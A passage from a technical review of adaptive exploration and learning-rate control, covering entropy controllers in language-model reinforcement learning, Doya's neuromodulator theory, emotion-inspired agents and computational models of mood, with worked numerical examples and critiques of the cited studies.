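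Experiments that intervene on entropy are more informative. Cui and colleagues devised KL-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens that lower entropy most, roughly those that are both likely and advantageous. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, entropy with KL-Cov was more than ten times higher than in ordinary training after entropy in ordinary training had levelled off. KL-Cov also raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. It has no target entropy, so it slows the fall without holding entropy at a chosen level.

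*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods and found no such consistent benefit. Runs that kept more entropy were not reliably more accurate, so a controller can hold entropy exactly at a target that is not a good one. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, against 77.2% for the best method. Clip-Cov, a close relative of KL-Cov, gave the best average for the smaller model, but the larger model's accuracy under it fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

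### A floor under entropy

A fixed entropy bonus works poorly here. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tried five coefficients on one model. At 0.0001, entropy still fell toward zero. At 0.0005 and above, it eventually rose sharply and ruined the model. The right value also depended on the problems. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another. A higher sampling temperature doesn't solve the problem either, as *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites findings that it only delays the collapse in entropy.

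He et al. instead adjust the entropy bonus's coefficient during training. The coefficient starts at zero, and the target entropy is 0.2. After each step, the controller raises the coefficient by 0.005 if entropy is below the target and lowers it by 0.005 if entropy is above it. The controller applies the bonus only while entropy is at or below the target.

For example, if entropy is 0.15 on two successive steps, the coefficient rises to 0.005 and then to 0.010. If entropy then jumps to 0.25, the bonus stops at once, although the stored coefficient falls by only 0.005. Switching off the bonus probably matters a great deal, because a constant coefficient of 0.005 was among those that ruined the model. This controller always changes the coefficient by the same amount, whereas soft actor-critic makes larger corrections when entropy is further from its target. It also sets only a floor on entropy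 and does nothing to bring high entropy down.

To test the controller, He and colleagues used a training setup with four updates per batch of answers, in which entropy collapsed quickly without the controller. With the controller on, entropy did not collapse and test scores were higher. But entropy remained unstable, and they advise against the method for runs with many updates per batch.

Making only one update per batch, so that the model always learns from fresh answers, also prevented the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, without an entropy controller, scored 69.2% and 53.3% on two years of a mathematics competition and 50.5% on a coding test. The released model of the same size, trained with the full method, scored 70.2%, 54.6% and 47.6%. The controller is thus useful mainly for countering a collapse that making several updates per batch worsens. *Revisiting Entropy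 Regularization* (2025), which proposes its own adaptive coefficient, notes that researchers still dispute whether this kind of training needs an entropy bonus.

### Correcting in both directions

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, control entropy without a bonus. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training only on successful answers lowers entropy and training only on failed ones raises it. Their controller therefore changes how much each kind counts. It multiplies the effect of successes by 1 + k and that of failures by 1 − k, where

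k = P × (current entropy − target) + I × (sum of past differences)

P and I are constants that the engineer chooses. If P is 1, the past differences sum to zero, and entropy is 0.2 below the target, then k is −0.2. Successes then get 0.8 times their usual weight and failures get 1.2 times theirs, which pushes entropy up. If entropy is above the target, successes get more weight than usual and failures get less.

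Engineers call this proportional-integral control. The first term responds to the present gap. The second builds up while the gap persists, so it can remove a small error that the first would leave. Yang and colleagues prove that the first term is enough when the model learns from answers it has just generated, but that the controller needs both terms when the answers come from an earlier version of the model. In the final design, the controller changes the weights only for tokens that the model gives a high probability, such as above 95%, because these affect entropy most.

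They report that the method kept entropy stable during training on more than a million prompts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it scored higher overall in mathematics than QuestA and JustRL, two other models built from the same base. Those models were trained with different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy control.

### How success and failure reach the setting

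A target controller doesn't compare scores, unlike Agent57's bandit, which picks an exploration setting because episodes played with it scored well. If two robots have the same entropy, target and coefficient, the controller makes the same correction to both, even if one reaches the 10-point station every time and the other never does. If the target is badly chosen, the controller keeps returning the robot's entropy to it, however many episodes fail.

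Rewards affect the coefficient only by changing the policy. In soft actor-critic, the coefficient needed to maintain a given entropy depends on the gap between the agent's value estimates for its actions. If the reward for both of the robot's turns increases by 10 points, the gap stays the same, and so does the coefficient that keeps its choices at 90 to 10. If only the reward for the better turn increases, the gap widens and the coefficient has to rise to maintain the same entropy.

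In language-model training, the link between success and the setting can even reverse. Successes tend to lower entropy, so a run of them can lead the controller to encourage more exploration. But Cui and colleagues show that a success to which the model had assigned a low probability tends to raise entropy, which calls for encouraging exploration less. And if every answer to a problem is wrong, they all get an advantage of zero under the common method of scoring each answer against its group's average. He and colleagues drop such groups from the batch, so total failure on a problem has no effect on the policy or, through it, on the coefficient.

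### After training

These controllers adjust learning, and they normally stop when training ends. Soft actor-critic outputs the trained networks but not the temperature. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated their agents without randomness, using the policy's average action. A language model's entropy bonus is part of the training objective, so it has no role once the model's weights are fixed.

The controller's effect on the weights remains after training, so a model trained at a higher entropy may still give more varied answers. Whoever runs the model can also set a fixed sampling temperature, which the entropy controller does not adjust. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained two models at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.6 and tested both at 0.6.

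## What has been built by tying emotions to learning settings?

An animal's brain must also set how fast it learns, how far ahead it looks and how much it explores, without an engineer to choose the values. In the late 1990s, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that a few brain chemicals control these settings, and that emotion should be understood as part of the same system. Other researchers have since tested his proposal on animals or built agents in which fear, anger or stress changes a setting.

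### Doya's proposal

Neuromodulators are brain chemicals, such as serotonin, whose effects can last a long time. The cells that make them sit in a few small areas, but their fibres reach much of the brain, which would suit a signal that has to affect all learning at once. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, Doya (1999) matched four neuromodulators to quantities in reinforcement learning. He developed the idea in a 2002 journal paper.

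| Neuromodulator | Quantity | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error | Estimates go up |
| Serotonin | Discount factor (γ) | Distant rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature (β) | Choices follow the estimates more closely |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate (α) | Each error moves the estimates further |

Dopamine differs from the other three because a prediction error is a signal that changes at every step, not a setting.

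Doya complained that neurobiologists had mostly studied emotions as emergency programs, such as escaping and freezing. He thought emotions' effect on learning was just as important, and suggested that many mental disorders result from learning systems that run out of control. He didn't match particular emotions to particular learning settings in that early statement, and later designers did this themselves with little to guide them.

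### How the mapping has fared

The link between dopamine and prediction errors has the most support, although researchers have since connected dopamine with movement and motivation too. OIST summarizes a series of experiments prompted by the serotonin link. In 2011, Miyazaki and colleagues found that serotonin cells in rats fired more while the animals waited for food or water. Several laboratories later activated these cells with light, and the animals became more willing to wait or persist for delayed rewards. This is better evidence than the recordings because the experimenters caused the activity.

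Still, an animal may wait longer for reasons other than a higher discount factor, such as greater confidence that the food is coming. Miyazaki and colleagues reported in 2018 that the effect on patience depends on how probable the reward is and how uncertain its timing is, so the animal's expectations matter. Other experiments link the same cells to switching choices when the rewards for two options swap. In 2021, Grossman and colleagues proposed that serotonin tracks recent prediction errors and helps adjust the learning rate, the role Doya assigned to acetylcholine.

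More noradrenaline could mean more random choices or less random ones, depending on whether it comes in short bursts or as a high steady level. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, point out that Doya relied on evidence about bursts, which go with an animal's engagement in a task. A high steady level goes with distraction and exploration.

Peter Dayan and Angela Yu proposed instead that noradrenaline and acetylcholine both signal uncertainty. If a station gives the delivery robot 10 points or nothing with equal odds, an empty visit is a case of expected uncertainty, which they assign to acetylcholine. If the station has closed, a long series of empty visits produces unexpected uncertainty, which they assign to noradrenaline. Lee and colleagues consider Doya's mapping influential but possibly too simple, and they leave serotonin out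 of their agent because the evidence on it is inconsistent.

### Keeping the changes that seem to help

In *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Schweighofer and Doya proposed a way for a brain or an agent to find good values for all three settings. The method makes a small random change to a setting, checks whether reward improves, and shifts the setting in the direction of changes that came with an improvement.

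To judge improvement, the agent keeps two running averages of reward. M is a medium-term average, and L is a long-term average that follows M more slowly:

M ← M + (r − M)/τ₁

L ← L + (M − L)/τ₂

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are time constants, and larger values make an average slower to change. If M is above L, things have recently been going better than usual. The agent uses each setting at its base value, b, plus some random noise, which it redraws every so many steps. It then updates the base value:

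b ← b + μ(M − L) × noise

The constant μ determines how fast the base value changes. (For a setting such as γ, which must stay between 0 and 1, b has to be on a scale that keeps the result within those limits.)

Suppose the robot's inverse temperature has a base value of 2.0, the current noise is +0.3 and μ is 1. If M is 0.6 and L is 0.5, the base rises by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, to 2.03. If M is 0.4, the base falls to 1.97. Reward changes unrelated to the noise are as likely to coincide with positive noise as with negative noise, so their effects on the base cancel over time.

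If the averages are slow enough, this method can detect effects that take many updates to appear, which a meta-gradient can't. It also doesn't require the separate episodes or list of options that Agent57's bandit uses. However, learning is slow and noisy, especially when several settings vary at once and the agent can't identify which one helped.

A bad stretch can move the setting up or down, as with Agent57's bandit. When M is below L, the base falls if the noise was positive and rises if it was negative.

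Schweighofer and Doya tested the algorithm on a simulated task taken from an experiment with people. At each step, one of four images appeared and the agent pressed one of two buttons. One button brought a gain and the other a loss. The press also determined the next image, and the agent sometimes had to accept less now to get more later, so a short horizon was a handicap. They report that the algorithm reliably found suitable settings on this task and on a problem in motor control, and that it kept adjusting them when the environment changed.

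The algorithm adds settings of its own. It has two shared time constants, and each setting it controls needs its own μ, noise variance and interval between noise draws. An engineer who uses it to avoid choosing three numbers may therefore have to choose eleven others. Schweighofer and Doya raise this problem themselves and ask whether the new numbers would need another level of learning.

They also suggest that the brain might carry the comparison of M and L through dopamine's bursts and its steady level. Dopamine would then tune the settings as well as the estimates.

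### Predicting mice from stress and temperament

In *Stress, noradrenaline, and realistic prediction of mouse behaviour using reinforcement learning*, Lukšys, Sandi and Gerstner (2008) instead inferred learning settings from the behavior of real animals, then asked whether stress and temperament could predict them.

In one experiment, 64 hungry mice were trained to earn a food pellet by poking their noses into a hole when a light came on. Half the mice came from a calm strain and half from an anxious one. Before each of the eight daily sessions, half the mice spent 30 minutes on a raised platform, which mice find stressful. On three of the days, some mice received a drug that raised or lowered their noradrenaline.

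For each mouse and day, the researchers searched for the learning rate, inverse temperature and discount factor that made a simulated mouse behave most like the real one. They compared the two on seven measures, such as response time and the number of pellets left uneaten. The match passed a fairly lenient statistical test in 92% of cases.

They then trained a small neural network to predict the three settings from each mouse's strain, anxiety, response to novelty, hunger, stress, drug treatment, and successes and misses on the previous day. The network's predictions closely matched the averages for whole groups of mice. For individual mice, it explained only about a quarter of the variation (38% for the discount factor, 28% for the inverse temperature and 8% for the learning rate).

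Some differences between groups are relevant to moods. Anxious mice had shorter horizons than calm ones. According to the trained network, stress made the calm mice's choices less random. It did not have this effect on the anxious mice, but it shortened their horizons. The previous day's performance affected the predicted settings more than anxiety did, and the number of rewards a mouse had received was the main influence on its discount factor.

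The drug results support a link between neuromodulators and learning settings but not a one-to-one mapping. Lowering noradrenaline made the anxious mice's choices more random, as Doya's proposal predicts, but it also lengthened the calm mice's horizons, and Doya assigned control of the horizon to serotonin.

All these settings are inferred from a model with only three adjustable numbers, so any change in a mouse, such as a sore paw, would show up as a change in one of them. A good fit shows that changing the settings is enough to reproduce the behavior, but not that the brain contains such settings.

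### Two designs that disagree about fear

In 2012, two groups built agents that kept Doya's four quantities but replaced the chemicals with emotions. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) describe both in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of 52 papers.

| Quantity | Shi and colleagues | Von Haugwitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | Joy | Joy |
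| Randomness of choice | Anger | Anger |
| Learning rate (α) | Fear | Surprise, as 1 − α |
| Discount factor (γ) | Relief | Fear, as 1 − γ |

Fear controls a different parameter in each design. Suppose the delivery robot hits a wall and becomes "afraid". In Shi's design, fear sets the learning rate, so the collision changes the robot's estimates a lot and it soon learns to avoid that wall. In von Haugwitz's, fear sets 1 − γ, so the robot becomes short-sighted. At a fear level of 0.01, γ is 0.99 and the robot still prefers the 10-point station thirty steps away. At 0.1, γ is 0.9, and once its estimates have adjusted to the new γ, the robot chooses the 1-point station next door.

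Either effect is a reasonable guess about fear, since people learn quickly from a frightening event and tend to focus on immediate danger. The treatment of surprise is harder to defend because the formula, if taken literally, gives a more surprised agent a lower learning rate, whereas an unexpected change in the world is usually a reason to learn faster. It is also unclear whether an angry agent acts more or less randomly, because Moerland and colleagues write β for the temperature, while Doya used the same letter for its inverse.

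Fear also has different causes in the two designs. In Shi's design, fear comes from growing punishments and anger from shrinking rewards. Von Haugwitz and colleagues derived emotions from internal drives, such as hunger and restlessness, using fuzzy-logic rules, but Moerland and colleagues found no explanation of those rules. The two kinds of fear therefore differ in both cause and effect.

No experiment has settled the disagreement. Shi's agent had to steer around obstacles, whereas von Haugwitz's agents competed with one another, so the two sets of results can't be compared.

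Williams and colleagues (2015) trained a navigating robot's network to connect signals such as pain, progress and novelty with the robot's settings in whatever way improved performance, instead of guessing the connections. One unit responded to progress and control and made the robot faster, while the other responded to pain and novelty and made it slower. The researchers named the units "happy" and "fear" only after training, so the names describe a pattern that improved performance. However, the researchers had decided in advance that there would be two units and what signals they could receive.

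### Does feeling good mean exploring more?

Joost Broekens and colleagues focused on one dimension, valence, which they computed by comparing the agent's recent average reward with its long-term average. Much like the comparison in Schweighofer and Doya's algorithm, this is a running summary of reward, but it directly affects the agent's choices. In one 2007 experiment, valence set β in softmax selection, which controlled how closely the agent followed its estimates. In another, the agent simulated possible actions internally before choosing one, and valence set a threshold that controlled how deep the simulation went.

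Moerland and colleagues list the work on softmax selection among the studies that showed improved exploration. Hogewoning and colleagues then combined this approach with Schweighofer and Doya's to try to get the strengths of both.

Designers who let valence control exploration must decide whether positive valence should increase or reduce it. Schweighofer and Doya recommend making choices less random as an agent earns more, since success suggests that its estimates are good. But in an agent that Kubota and Wakisaka built in 2010, happiness leads to exploration by switching the agent to values that favour places it has not visited recently. The psychological theory of Herz and colleagues also links good moods with exploring. The better direction may depend on whether the agent's world is stable or changing, so success with either doesn't show that the designers have modelled mood correctly.

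### Weak tests

Most of the agents in the survey by Moerland and colleagues don't change learning settings. The survey lists five ways designers use an emotion: they add it to the reward, treat it as part of the agent's state, use it to adjust learning settings, use it to influence the choice of action, or display it without letting it affect the agent. Designers derive emotions from many sources, including bodily needs, novelty, value estimates and hand-written rules.

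In the survey by Moerland and colleagues, agents with emotions earned more reward or learned faster on a variety of tasks, but the tests had weaknesses. Most researchers built their own small worlds, often simple grids, and Moerland and colleagues found no case of one group reusing another's emotional scenario. Many papers left out details needed to rebuild the agent. In two well-known designs, the emotional agent also received an estimate of its distance from the goal, which the agent it was compared with did not have.

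Many of the studies included a baseline agent without emotions. That comparison is necessary, but it can't isolate the emotion's contribution. If "fear" raises one agent's learning rate in a changing world while the baseline's rate stays fixed, the emotional agent may perform better just because its rate can change. A fairer baseline would also adapt its learning rate, using a signal unrelated to emotion.

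### Uncertainty without emotional labels

The agent that Lee and colleagues built in 2024 shows how far the biological approach can go without emotions. It has many separate learners, all estimating the same payoffs. The agent treats their disagreement, E, as uncertainty that more experience could remove. It also estimates A, how much the payoffs themselves vary. It then computes

α = E/(E + A)

β = 1/(average E)

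Suppose A is 1. Just after the world changes, the learners disagree strongly and E might be 4, so the learning rate is 0.8 and the inverse temperature is 0.25. The agent learns fast and acts almost at random. Once E has fallen to 0.25, the learning rate is 0.2 and the inverse temperature is 4, so the agent learns slowly and mostly picks the option it estimates to be best.

Lee and colleagues tested their agent on a five-armed bandit problem whose payoffs changed from time to time. Over 210 runs, they compared it with two standard methods, a softmax policy and a version of UCB that discounts old evidence. Their agent did worse right after a change, while it was exploring, but better later, and its total losses were lower. Versions that received the true uncertainties did better still, which suggests that the formulas are sound but the uncertainty estimates need improving.

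A bandit problem has no future states to plan for, so this experiment provides no evidence about discounting. It also doesn't show that the biology was necessary. Lee and colleagues note that their learning-rate formula resembles the one in a Kalman filter, a standard engineering tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy readings. An engineer could have arrived at much the same controller without knowing about acetylcholine. Neither of the two methods it was compared with was a Kalman filter.

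Like IDBD, the agent doesn't distinguish better outcomes from worse ones. If the rewards from every arm suddenly increased, its learning rate and temperature could rise just as they would if those rewards fell.

### From *Mood Swings* to *Mood Manifolds*

*Mood Swings* (Fumarola and Ruan, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes an agent whose "computational mood" consists of three numbers. One, called dopamine gain, multiplies the prediction error. The other two are named after serotonin; one rewards randomness, and the other subtracts points when the agent is near a hazard. The full paper, *Mood Manifolds*, reports tests of 36 combinations of these numbers in a maze game modelled on *Pac-Man*, with five training runs for each combination.

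| Mood | Dopamine gain | Randomness bonus | Hazard penalty | Average return | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 134 | 2.1% |
| High dopamine | 4 | 0 | 0 | 155 | 4.2% |
| High serotonin | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 124 | 0.7% |
| Hazard penalty only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 115 | 0.7% |
| Randomness bonus only | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 128 | 2.5% |

The high-serotonin agent's caution comes from the hazard penalty, since the randomness bonus alone didn't reduce collisions. The penalty depends on the agent's distance from the nearest dangerous ghost, a measure the designers supplied. Any agent that loses points for approaching ghosts should learn to avoid them, whatever its designers call the penalty.

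The dopamine result, a doubling of collisions, is more puzzling. In simple learning rules, multiplying every error by 4 is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 4, so this "dopamine" plays the role that Doya assigned to acetylcholine. But Fumarola and Ruan trained the agent with Adam, which normalizes gradients, so with no randomness bonus a constant multiplier should mostly cancel out. They also limited large gradients, which could leave some effect, but the doubling still needs an explanation.

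The claim that the agent can change its mood instantly, without any change to its weights, is a more serious problem. All three numbers act only while the agent is learning, so changing them can't affect its actions once its weights are frozen. The paper includes graphs of an agent that becomes cautious halfway through a test episode, but the traces are labelled "illustrative" in the caption, and the paper states that no learning takes place during tests.

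Another version of *Mood Manifolds* corrects this. It is undated but probably later, since it uses the earlier kind of method as a baseline. Fumarola and Ruan prove the simple point that a number used only in training cannot change how a frozen policy acts if the policy never receives it. They replace the three numbers with a weight on reward, a weight on hazard cost and an action temperature, and give the policy all three as inputs.

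The agent estimates future reward and future cost separately, weights each according to its mood, and subtracts the cost from the reward. Suppose it expects 10 points of reward and 4 of cost from a short path, and 7 and 0.5 from a longer one. In the reward-seeking mood, reward has a weight of 2 and cost a weight of 0.25, so the paths are worth 19 and about 13.9, and the agent takes the short one. In the cautious mood, the weights are 1 and 2, so the paths are worth 2 and 6, and the agent takes the longer one.

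This version has much better evidence. Fumarola and Ruan trained each method 12 times on the maze game and on a second game with lava and monsters, and compared their agent with seven alternatives. One score measured the range of tradeoffs between reward and safety that each method could offer. In the maze game, their agent scored 0.90, a library of 64 specialist policies scored 0.85, and the method that used mood only in training scored 0.39. When an alarm switched the agent from the seeking mood to the cautious one, the chance of a collision afterwards fell from 6.1% to 1.7%.

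But little of the biology remains. Fumarola and Ruan now say that they use its vocabulary "only as a naming guide" and place their method in the established field of agents that take preferences as inputs. An ordinary agent that received the same three numbers alongside its view of the maze scored 0.72. The further gains came from the network's design and the separate estimates of reward and cost, not from anything specific to moods. The discount factor stays at 0.99 throughout, and the mood doesn't develop from the agent's experience. The system draws the mood at random for each training episode, and after training a person or another program has to set it.

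### Stress as a learning-rate controller

*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) ties three emotional variables to learning settings. "Stress" raises the learning rate, and "curiosity" controls the bonus for randomness. "Confidence" limits how far the policy can change in one update, so an agent with stable value estimates changes its policy in smaller steps.

Stress, σ, is a running average of bad surprises. When an outcome is worse than expected, the size of the error counts toward it, while a pleasant surprise counts as zero:

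σ ← 0.95σ + 0.05 × bad surprise

α = 0.0003 × (1 + 5 tanh σ)

Tanh rises from 0 toward 1, so stress can raise the learning rate to at most six times its base value. If stress starts at zero and the agent gets 4 points less than it expected, stress rises to 0.2 and the learning rate roughly doubles. Without further shortfalls, stress halves about every 14 steps.

Tiwari tested the agent on balancing a pole on a moving cart. After 500 episodes, he tripled the strength of gravity and doubled the weight of the pole without giving the agent any signal of the change. He also tested it in a maze with a single reward. He compared EILS with PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on, and with PPO plus a common novelty bonus called RND, running each five times.

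| Agent | Success in the maze | Success at balancing | Episodes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.4% | 18.6% | Never recovered |
| PPO with RND | 55.2% | 25.1% | More than 800 |
| EILS | 88.7% | 76.5% | 45 |

The differences are large, but the balancing test was hardly fair to PPO. PPO's learning rate followed a fixed schedule that had reduced it to about 0.00001 by the time gravity changed, while EILS had a base rate thirty times higher and could raise it to 0.0018. PPO's failure therefore mostly reflects the known weakness of fixed schedules when the environment changes.

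Tiwari also tested EILS with the effect of stress switched off, and it failed to recover. This suggests that the higher learning rate mattered, but it isn't evidence that stress is a good way to control the rate. After the change, stress rose to 3.5 and later settled at about 4. At both levels, the formula gives almost exactly the maximum rate, so for nearly all of the recovery the controller behaved like a constant rate of 0.0018. The paper doesn't compare EILS with that constant rate or with an ordinary adaptive method such as IDBD.

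There are other reasons to be cautious about Tiwari's results. Gravity changed halfway through the 1,000-episode runs, leaving 500 episodes, so it is unclear how he could have measured a recovery time of more than 800. His formula for curiosity makes the agent act more randomly once its surroundings become familiar, but his explanation of the maze result depends on the opposite. He describes a third task, in which the rewards for two keys swap, but gives no results for it.

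The label "stress" influenced one design choice, which was to count only bad surprises. An engineer thinking only about changing environments might have counted good surprises too, since they also show that the agent's estimates are out of date. An experiment could test whether ignoring them helps by comparing EILS with a version that averages the size of every error. Tiwari didn't run that comparison, so we can't tell from his results whether the emotional idea improved on a plain controller.

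## Can a mood be computed from recent rewards and used to speed learning?

In Tiwari's agent, a running average of bad surprises raises the learning rate. Either number could be considered the agent's mood. The learning rate is a setting, whereas the running average is a signal that tracks how outcomes have compared with expectations. Several researchers who study mood in people think mood is a signal. They propose that it changes how good later rewards seem, and that this helps a person or an animal learn faster.

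### Why the difference matters

A mood signal added to the reward can raise an estimate after a disappointing result, which a change in learning rate can't do. Suppose the delivery robot's estimate for a station is 5 and it receives a reward of 4 there. The estimate falls to 4.9 with a learning rate of 0.1 and to 4.5 with a rate of 0.5, and no positive rate can make it rise. But if a good mood adds 3 to each reward, the 4 counts as 7 and the estimate rises.

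A signal of this kind also has a natural zero, where outcomes match expectations. It is positive when outcomes are better than expected and negative when they are worse, whereas a learning rate of 0.5 doesn't indicate whether outcomes are good or bad.

*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) cites findings that rewards have less effect on the later choices of people in a depressed mood. Either a lower learning rate or a lower value placed on each reward could explain this, but the two predict different long-run estimates. If a station always gives a reward of 10, a robot that learns slowly will still eventually estimate 10, while a robot that registers every reward at half its value will settle at 5. An analysis of earlier experiments favoured the lower-value explanation. That is evidence against treating low mood as a low learning rate, but it doesn't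 show that mood shifts each reward by a fixed amount, since halving every reward would also fit.

### Mood as momentum

Eldar and colleagues build on an experiment in which people chose between guaranteed payments and gambles and rated their happiness after every two or three choices. Happiness depended much more on whether people were doing better than expected than on their total winnings. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result. The model that fitted the ratings adds up recent payments, expectations and prediction errors, giving less weight to older ones. Prediction errors had more weight than the expected values of the gambles.

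Surprises seem to change mood, and other experiments suggest that mood affects how later rewards are perceived. Eldar and colleagues argue that the brain does this, even though it distorts judgement, because rewards from different sources often improve or worsen together. When the weather improves, for example, every tree in a valley bears more fruit. An animal that learns about each tree separately has to discover the improvement at every tree. An animal that has had several good surprises in a row could instead raise its expectations for the next tree faster than that tree's own fruit would justify.

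Their method needs two updates after each reward:

m ← m + k(r − V − m)

V ← V + α(r + f × m − V)

The first line updates the mood, m, as a running average of prediction errors, and k sets how fast the mood changes. The second is the ordinary update of the estimate, V, with a bonus, f × m, added to the reward, where the constant f sets how strongly mood biases the reward. Rewards here arrive immediately, so the rule needs no discount factor. Both lines use the values of m and V from before the visit.

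Suppose a station's payments rise by 1 point per visit, starting at 6. The robot's estimate is 5 and its mood is zero. Both α and k are 0.5, and f is 1.

| Visit | Reward | Estimate before the visit, no mood | Estimate before the visit, with mood | Mood before the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.25 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.13 | 7.75 | 1.25 |
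| 5 | 10 | 8.06 | 9 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 11 | 9.03 | 10.13 | 1.13 |

By the sixth visit, the estimate without mood is almost 2 points too low, and it will stay about that far behind as long as payments keep rising. With mood, the gap is less than 1 point at the sixth visit and eventually settles at 1 point.

Mood also speeds learning when the rewards at several places change together. Suppose the robot visits four stations in turn, expecting a reward of 5 at each, and finds that each now gives 10. Without mood, one visit raises each estimate to 7.5. With mood, the four estimates rise to 7.5, 8.75, 9.38 and 9.69, because the robot carries its good mood from one station to the next. It does this without having learned that the stations are connected.

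A statistician would handle this by working out which stations share a common cause and updating them all after each surprise. Eldar and colleagues note that this may not be feasible if an animal doesn't know how many common causes there are or which places they affect. A single running average is an approximation that needs little computation and treats places visited close together in time as related.

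The approximation does badly when the stations aren't connected. If only the first station had improved, the robot would still have raised its estimate for the second from 5 to 6.25, although the second gave exactly the reward the robot expected. Even when the stations are connected, the mood can last too long. If the robot goes round the four stations again, its estimate for the first rises to 11.1, above the true 10. Eldar and colleagues say that a mood is most useful if it lasts only until expectations catch up with the change. They cite the finding that people's happiness returns to its usual level even after they win a lottery.

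### How moods start to swing

If the bias is too strong, the robot's mood can change even when nothing else does. Suppose a station gives a reward of 10 every time, the robot's estimate is 8, and f is 3 instead of 1.

| Visit | Reward | Estimate before the visit | Mood before the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | −1 |
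| 6 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| 7 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The seventh row is the same as the first, so the cycle repeats forever. A reward slightly better than expected lifts the mood, which makes the next rewards look better than they are, and the estimate climbs to 12. The real reward then falls short of the estimate, and the same process runs in reverse. The swings die out if f is smaller and grow if it is larger.

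Eldar and colleagues suggest that a loop like this could contribute to bipolar disorder. In their account, the biased rewards also affect the mood, which they don't do in the two equations. A person in a good mood gets more good surprises partly because everything seems better, and those surprises improve the mood again. If the robot computes its mood from biased rewards, lasting swings begin when f reaches 1.5. If α is also lowered to 0.1, so that the estimate adapts more slowly than the mood, they begin at 1.1. This agrees with Eldar and colleagues' suggestion that people become emotionally unstable when mood strongly affects perception or when expectations are slow to adjust.

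An unsuitable learning rate can also keep the mood low. Suppose a station gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal odds, and the robot learns at a rate of 0.3 when the reward is better than expected and 0.1 when it is worse. Leaving aside the mood's own effect on learning, the robot's estimate settles around 7.5, where upward and downward changes balance. The true average is 5, so rewards fall short of the estimate by 2.5 on average, and the mood hovers around −2.5. Swapping the two rates would lower the estimate to 2.5 and raise the mood to +2.5. In this model, the learning rate helps determine the mood but is separate from it. Eldar and colleagues suggest that low serotonin may contribute to depression by weakening learning from bad outcomes, which keeps expectations too high and leads to repeated disappointment.

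A single positive-to-negative scale can't explain the difference between an anxious mood and an irritable one, which was McGuire's objection to Wong's theory. In *The computational psychopathology of emotion*, Erdman and Eldar (2023) propose that a mood may be a sum of successive emotions, so there would be as many kinds of mood as kinds of emotion. They keep the self-intensifying bias as one cause of excessive moods and add two more: misjudging how predictable the world is and misjudging how much one can control it.

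### Average advantage

Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv (2022), in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage*, give mood a different job, which is to help an agent improve its policy. The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of what the agent would normally do in that state:

advantage = Q − V

If the robot turns left half the time, and left is worth 4 points and right is worth 8, the junction is worth 6 on average. So turning right has an advantage of 2 and turning left has an advantage of −2. Bennett and colleagues propose that the valence of mood is a running average of the advantages of recent actions, in which older actions count for progressively less.

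The advantage model of mood is close to a running average of prediction errors. If the robot's estimates are accurate, the prediction error after an action equals the action's advantage on average, plus noise from luck. But the two can differ when the robot learns what another action would have given. Suppose it expects 5 points from either turn at a junction, goes right and receives 5, so there is no prediction error. It then learns that left would have given 10. If it is equally likely to turn either way, the junction is now worth 7.5, and going right has an advantage of −2.5. People's moods respond to news about what they missed, and the advantage model can explain this.

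It also implies that unusual choices should affect mood more than habitual ones. If the robot turns left 99% of the time, the junction's average value is 4.04, so a left turn has an advantage of only −0.04 and a right turn has an advantage of nearly 4. Bennett and colleagues suggest that this explains the finding that people's feelings about an outcome depend on how typical the action that led to it was.

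The model speeds learning through momentum, a standard optimization technique in which a learner adds part of its previous step to the current one. If the learner carries over half and every update pushes by 1 in the same direction, its steps grow to nearly 2. If the pushes alternate between 1 and −1, its steps shrink to about 0.67. The learner therefore speeds up where the evidence is consistent and is less affected by noise.

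An agent that learns a policy makes each action more likely in proportion to that action's advantage. To add momentum exactly, the agent would have to store a separate running total for every weight in its network, possibly millions of numbers. Bennett and colleagues argue that mood can approximate momentum with one number. In the simplest version, the agent adds a multiple of its mood to the advantage of the action it has just taken.

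If the robot keeps taking the same action in the same state, the approximation is exact, because all the past pushes were on that action. Otherwise, it can credit the wrong action. Suppose a left turn at one junction has an advantage of 2, a right turn at the next has an advantage of −0.5, and half of the first advantage carries over to the second step. Exact momentum makes the left turn at the first junction still more likely and the right turn at the second less likely. An agent that uses its mood adds the carried-over 1 to −0.5, gets 0.5, and makes the right turn more likely despite its negative advantage.

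This error is the same carry-over that people notice in moods, when a success in one matter makes an unrelated one seem to be going well. An agent with exact momentum would not make it. Using a single number saves memory and, as in the valley of fruit trees, may even help when one success makes others more likely. Whether it usually helps more than it harms depends on the environment and can't be determined from its match with known effects on human mood.

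### Moody agents in social dilemmas

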